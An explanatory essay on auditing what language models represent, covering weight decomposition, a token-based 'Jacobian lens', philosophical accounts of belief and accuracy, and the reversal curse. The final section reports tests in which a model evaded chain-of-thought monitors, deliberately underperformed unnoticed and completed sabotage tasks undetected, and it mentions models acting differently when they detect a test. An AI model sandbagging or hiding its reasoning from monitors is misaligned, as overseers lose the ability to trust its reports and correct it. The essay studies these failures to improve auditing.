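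The main drawback is that researchers usually have to know which quantity to look for, as the team that studied Haiku did. With a dictionary, they can at least find something nobody expected.

### Dividing the weights instead

Another approach looks for parts in what the network does with its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and defines a mechanism as a vector in the same space, because training stores everything the network learns in its weights. This definition allows for mechanisms that involve many units, overlap with each other or have several dimensions. The mechanisms have to add up to the real weights, each should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input.

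The first method of this kind was expensive, because every mechanism took up as much memory as the whole network. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made it cheaper by dividing each weight matrix into small pieces:

*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + *u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures the activation along one direction, *v*, and writes the result along another, *u*. As with activations, many different sums give the same total. Suppose a layer of the toy weather network passes its two numbers on unchanged. We can divide its weights into a piece that passes on the first unit and a piece that passes on the second. We can also divide them into a piece for temperature and a piece for wind, since

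(0.8, 0.6)(0.8, 0.6)ᵀ + (−0.6, 0.8)(−0.6, 0.8)ᵀ

comes to the same matrix. To choose between the two, we can look at which pieces the network needs. If a report is only about temperature, its activation might be (2.4, 1.8), which is 3 along the temperature direction and 0 along the wind direction. In the second division, we can delete the wind piece without changing anything. In the first, deleting either piece does damage. So if most reports are about either temperature or wind, the second division is better, because it needs fewer pieces for each input.

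To apply this idea to a whole network, the method gives each piece an importance *g* between 0 and 1 for each input. It then multiplies the piece by

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays as it is. A piece with an importance of 0 can end up anywhere between absent and complete, and the network's output should be the same wherever it ends up. Training minimises a sum of four terms:

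*L* = *L*_weights + β₁*L*_output + β₂*L*_layer + β₃*L*_importance

- *L*_weights measures how far the pieces are from adding up to the real weights.
- *L*_output measures how much the output changes when the random multipliers apply to every layer at once.
- *L*_layer measures the same thing one layer at a time, which makes training less noisy.
- *L*_importance adds up the importances, each raised to a power *p*, so that the method treats as many pieces as possible as unnecessary.

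β₁, β₂ and β₃ set the weight of the last three terms. This penalty doesn't encourage the splitting that troubles dictionaries. If the method divided a necessary piece in two, the network would need both halves, and the penalty would go up.

The researchers tried the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. Some of these networks packed more features into a layer than it had dimensions, and others spread a computation over several layers. The method recovered the right mechanisms in all of them, including two where the earlier method had failed. This shows that it can find separate parts where they exist, but the tests don't show whether language models have such parts.

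In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (April 2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied a successor method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about half the size of the smallest GPT-2. Random multipliers might miss a harmful combination of deletions, so the new method searches for the combinations that do the most damage. They report less splitting than with comparable methods that divide activations. Some of their pieces extend over several attention heads, including a pair that detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". They also used the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

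The method assumes that a network uses different parts for different inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues say that otherwise there would be no separate parts to find. They concede in a footnote that one first has to accept that such parts exist outside toy networks. A network that used all of one map for every geography question would be a hard case, because each question would require every piece of the map.

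Most of these pieces aren't true or false. The pair that detects "it is" works like a rule that the network may or may not use on a given input, and that may work well or badly. But a piece that detected "Eiffel Tower" and wrote "Paris" would come close to a stored claim, and it would be false if the tower were in Rome. A network can hold a claim this way, because each ROME edit has this form and adds one product of two vectors to a weight matrix. The team traced how its model chooses pronouns and closes brackets, so its results don't show whether training stores facts about the world in such pieces.

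### Directions that stand for words

A language model already has one fixed list of units, the tokens in its vocabulary. In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, described a tool that uses this list to read activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls it the Jacobian lens. It works like this:

1. Take the activation *h* at some layer and token, and calculate how a tiny change to it would change the activations in the final layer, at that token and at later ones. The result is a table of slopes called a Jacobian.
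2. Average these tables over many positions in 1,000 texts to get one matrix, *J*, for each layer.
3. Multiply *h* by *J*, then apply the step that the model normally uses to turn its final activation into a score for every token.

In symbols, with *W*_U for the matrix used in that last step,

scores = softmax(*W*_U norm(*J*h))

where "norm" rescales the vector and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens at the top of the list are the ones that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later, averaged over many contexts. This gives each token its own direction in each layer.

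The directions affect what the model reports. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" was high on the list just before the answer. They swapped its direction for that of "Rugby", and the model answered "Rugby". They also split the model's representations of various concepts into a part that a few word directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, but swapping it brought the new word into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5 per cent.

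So the word directions have a special role, at least in what the model can put into words, but they aren't a canonical decomposition. There are more tokens than dimensions, so many different sums of word directions fit the same activation, and the researchers choose one by limiting the number of words, usually to 25 at most. The list of tokens also comes from the model's designers. "Prompt injection", a kind of attack on language models, shows up as two words because it has no token of its own.

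A quantity represented on a curve also shows up as several words. When the researchers asked the model to count the characters in each line of a text, the lens gave "forty" after a line of 40 characters, along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". The instruction makes clear what the number refers to, so "forty" is close to a claim about the line, and it could be wrong.

A word on the list usually shows only that a concept is present. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about an old painting, "orange" came top at several layers, but the model wasn't representing the painting as orange, or an orange as being in any particular place. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the three are connected. The researchers accept this limitation and suspect that the model organises these concepts in some way that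 the lens can't detect.

A word's absence is just as hard to interpret. In one test, the model continued a past-tense passage in the correct tense, but "past" never appeared on the list. When the model was instead asked when the events took place, "past" appeared while it read the same passage. The model must have used the tense in both cases, but it represented the tense as a word only when asked about the timing.

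## How can a network's model be checked if it has no natural units?

As the example of *kill* and *humans* showed, an auditor can't tell from a list of active concepts which proposition a network represents. The auditor also needs to know the network's attitude to the proposition, because a network that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened, want one to happen, or just be supposing that one has. Each entry in Chalmers's proposed thought log would therefore contain a proposition and an attitude to it.

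David Lewis suggested a format for such entries in 1974, using an imaginary man called Karl. Each entry records that Karl believes or desires, to some degree and at some time, what a certain sentence expresses. A full log may be infinite, so Chalmers suggests logging only the currently active judgements or the most significant ones, or letting the auditor search for entries that meet some condition.

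Lewis's format requires a sentence, and a map-like state may not correspond to one. Chalmers counts such states as generalized propositional attitudes, a category that also includes a mouse's map of its surroundings and a thermostat's goal of 70 degrees.

Suppose a network represents three towns on a straight road, with A at 1 km, B at 10 km and C at 25 km. A log entry could contain a drawing of the road. It could also contain a set of possible worlds, meaning all the ways things could be with the towns at those places. It rains in A in some of these worlds and not in others, because the network's map doesn't include the weather.

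A single degree of belief for the whole map would be awkward, because the network might represent A's location with high confidence and C's with very little. The entry could instead give a probability to each possible layout, but the auditor would still need a way to check one large entry.

### Correct relative to what?

Frank Jackson, who helped to develop the jigsaw argument, has a definition of correctness that doesn't require a map to have basic parts. In *Representation, Truth, Realism* (Jackson, 2005), a state *S* represents correctly relative to a mapping *M* if and only if

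*M* takes *S* to a set of possible worlds *T*, and *T* contains the actual world.

The mapping matters because almost any state corresponds to many things. A barometer's reading corresponds to the air pressure, the coming weather and the state of the barometer's mechanism. If the mechanism jams, the reading may be wrong about the pressure and still right about the mechanism. Jackson thinks there is no single answer to what the reading represents, although some mappings interest us far more than others. We can ignore this problem with a map of the London Underground because travellers all use the same mapping.

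There is no agreed mapping for a network's activations, so an auditor has to choose one and defend it. A trained probe, the obvious choice, can hide the network's mistakes. Suppose a network places every town 5 km too far east. A linear probe trained on the true positions will learn to subtract 5 km, and its readings will be perfect. The mistake would appear only where the network uses the positions, for example to calculate each town's distance from a coastline it has placed correctly.

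Jackson sketches a way to choose the mapping for beliefs. A state represents whatever would have to be true for the actions it causes to satisfy the believer's desires, provided that the state's function is to fit the facts. For a network, the auditor should therefore examine which facts training shaped the state to track and how later layers use the state.

### How wrong is the map?

Under Jackson's definition, a map is either correct or incorrect. If one town is in the wrong place, the actual world isn't in the set, and the map is as incorrect as one that misplaces every town. An auditor will usually want to know how large the errors are.

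Suppose the towns are really at 0, 10 and 20 km, and compare the network's map with a second one:

| | True position | First map | Second map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 0 km | 1 km | 5 km |
| Town B | 10 km | 10 km | 15 km |
| Town C | 20 km | 25 km | 25 km |
| Mean error in position | | 2 km | 5 km |
| Mean error in distance between towns | | 3.3 km | 0 km |

The first map's errors are 1, 0 and 5 km, so the mean error is 2 km. If C has the only hospital, its 5 km error matters most, but the mean doesn't show it. The auditor could report the largest error as well, or give C more weight. If C counts eight times as much as each of the other towns, the mean rises to 41 ÷ 10, or 4.1 km.

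The second map is worse for finding a town by its coordinates but perfect for finding the distance between two towns. The auditor has to know what the map is for to choose between the two error figures, because neither is right for every use.

The mean also depends on which places go into it. Adding seven correctly placed towns to the first map would lower its mean error to 0.6 km, although C would still be 5 km out. Averaging over every point on the road would avoid the need to choose towns, but it would count a kilometre of empty moorland as much as a kilometre of city. So we can give a map a graded score without a privileged way of dividing it, but we still have to decide how much each place matters.

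### Letting the question set the grain

Another way to check a map is to test it on specific questions. "Is town C within 2 km of where it should be?" has two possible answers, while "Which 100-metre stretch of road is C on?" has hundreds. The map doesn't need to contain a part for either question. Each question serves as a unit for the check, and the auditor can make it as fine as the job requires.

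The auditor chooses what to check, but that choice doesn't affect what is true. Jackson compares it with asking for the cause of a traffic accident. The speed of the cars, the design of the road and the time a party started may all be causes. Our interests determine which one we call "the" cause, but not whether each was a cause. Similarly, a dot marked "New York" on a map shows the city's location and something about its size, and one can be accurate and the other inaccurate whichever we ask about.

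Logging the question that each belief answers also solves a problem with logging only sets of possible worlds. Hoek (2024), in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, describes Joe, who believes that a box contains exactly 13 cartons of a dozen eggs each. Joe hasn't done the multiplication, so he doesn't yet believe that the box contains 156 eggs. But the box contains 156 eggs in every world where it contains 13 such cartons, so if we logged only the set of worlds, we would attribute both beliefs to him. Hoek instead treats a belief as an answer to a specific question, so Joe can have an answer to "How many cartons?" without having one to "How many eggs?"

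An auditor who finds that a network has the right answer to one question should be careful about assuming that it has the right answer to another, even if the second answer follows logically from the first.

### One phone book, two questions

The same information can also be easy to use for one purpose and hard to use for another. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) gives the example of the reverse phone book, which lists people by number instead of by name. Computer hackers prized these books in the early 1980s because they could look up who had a number and use the name to win that person's trust. An ordinary phone book contains the same listings, but finding the owner of a number in it could mean reading hundreds of pages.

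Memory can work like this too. When someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is his neighbour in apartment 23-H, but when someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. Neither "Jack believes that Beatrice lives in 23-H" nor "Jack doesn't believe it" predicts both answers. Elga and Rayo therefore describe his state with an access table, which lists what information he can use in each kind of situation.

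Language models have a similar problem, which Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse in 2023. A model trained on "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey through Time*" often can't say who directed the film. Its access table would look like this:

| Question | Information the model can use |
|---|---|
| What did Daphne Barrington direct? | *A Journey through Time* |
| Who directed *A Journey through Time*? | Nothing relevant |

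A fair test requires a question whose answer follows from the original fact. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two names is not always enough. The reverse of "Alice's husband is Bob" is "Bob's wife is Alice", and a model that concluded "Bob's husband is Alice" would be making a different mistake from failing to reverse the fact.

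The problem persists, though researchers can now reduce it. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still lists it as a representative failure. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used controlled experiments and attributed the problem mainly to the order in which models read and write text, rather than to a failure to understand inverse relations. Training on both orders largely removed it. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's success rate from near zero to 50 per cent by changing its training data.

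It matters more to an auditor whether a model that can answer both questions has one fact or two. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* with several small models, including Google's Gemma-3 4B. After ordinary training on facts in one order, the models' accuracy was near zero in the other. The researchers then put a copy of each fact with some words hidden before the complete fact, so that the model learned to fill in the gaps. This raised Gemma's accuracy to 45 per cent on made-up celebrities and 17 per cent on facts about nonsense words. But accuracy stayed at zero if they never hid the name that the reverse question asks for.

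Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the activations for each fact with those for its reverse, and found that they were far apart. Some standard step could still have connected them, so the researchers subtracted the activation for each reversed fact from the activation for the original, and trained a linear probe to recognise these differences. With Gemma's kind of training, the probe couldn't distinguish them from the differences between unrelated facts. The researchers acknowledge that a more complicated connection is still possible, but the models seem to have stored each fact and its reverse separately.

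A model that has overcome the reversal curse may store each fact twice, once for each direction, like someone who owns one phone book sorted by name and another sorted by number. Updating a fact would then mean correcting both copies, and checking one copy would give no reason to trust the other.

### Confident answers that conflict

People can also give confident answers that contradict each other. Elga and Rayo describe a witness who, without hesitating, always picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups but always helps the police artist draw a fat man without a beard. An access table with one row for line-ups and one for sketches describes this witness much better than a record that they are 50 per cent sure about the beard, which would wrongly imply that they hesitate.

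Conflicts like this can help an auditor who doesn't know the facts. Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* discusses David Lewis's old beliefs about Princeton. Lewis thought that the railway ran north to south, that Nassau Street ran east to west, and that the two were parallel. Any two of these could be true together, but not all three. Someone could therefore tell that Lewis was wrong without visiting Princeton, but would need a visit or a good map to learn which belief was false. An auditor who asked about each belief without comparing the answers would miss the conflict.

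The result of a check also depends on how the question is asked. Egan describes Lucille, who can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but says "Yes, of course" when asked whether it was Gretl. An auditor who asked only the open question would conclude that she didn't know.

An auditor can't ask every question in every form, so they have to decide how finely to divide the rows of an access table. Elga and Rayo want the rows fine enough to account for as much of the subject's behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to show a pattern. A table with a row for every possible wording would be a transcript, with no pattern visible. There is probably no single right number of rows, just as there is probably no single right size for a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

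### Should auditors study behaviour instead?

If what a model can use depends so much on the situation, it may be better to start by studying what it does in many situations. Friedman and Duede argue for this in a May 2026 draft, *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They think probes are too coarse to distinguish between different states of mind.

The main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. Someone packing for a holiday might accept that it will rain without really believing it. They pack an umbrella either way, so a probe that found "it will rain" in use while they packed couldn't distinguish belief from acceptance. Distinguishing them requires changing the circumstances. A belief should change with the evidence, such as a new forecast, while an acceptance may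 also change with the stakes, for instance if bringing the umbrella would mean paying for a bigger suitcase.

Friedman and Duede suggest varying a language model's training or standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. They cite 2025 experiments by Geng and colleagues in which models gave opinions on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and then chose between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models debated or read about the topic, both their stated opinions and their choices often shifted. A log made at the start of a conversation could therefore be out of date by the end.

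They also want tests to be severe, meaning that a model without the ability in question would almost certainly fail. The next-turn test in the taxi-route experiments was not severe, because a model without a consistent street map could pass it.

Friedman and Duede's case for varying the circumstances is convincing, but behaviour can also mislead. They themselves point out that models' accounts of what they are doing are often wrong, that a model might behave differently when it detects a test, and that good behaviour in one setting doesn't guarantee it in another. An auditor may care most about a situation that can't safely be staged. Feng and colleagues trained a model to answer wrongly, and propositional probes recovered facts from it that its behaviour alone would not have revealed. Friedman and Duede object to making internal methods the main source of evidence, not to using them.

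Many auditors rely on a third source, the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This is the closest thing to a ready-made thought log because it is already in sentences. Chalmers warns that it can omit important steps and contain false reasons for an answer.

Monitoring a model's chain of thought may also be getting less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. The model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's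 *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

These results come mostly from tests in which people told the model to hide what it was doing. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and it reports that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol. But it concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. This makes even imperfect checks on internal states more valuable.

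Suppose a model gives a wrong answer in a chemistry test, and a reliable probe finds the right answer in its activations. The model might be hiding the answer, or, like Jack, it might have information that it can't use for this question. An auditor could ask the question again, in the same words, in a setting where the model has no reason to do badly. If it now answers correctly, it could use the information all along, and concealment becomes the more likely explanation.
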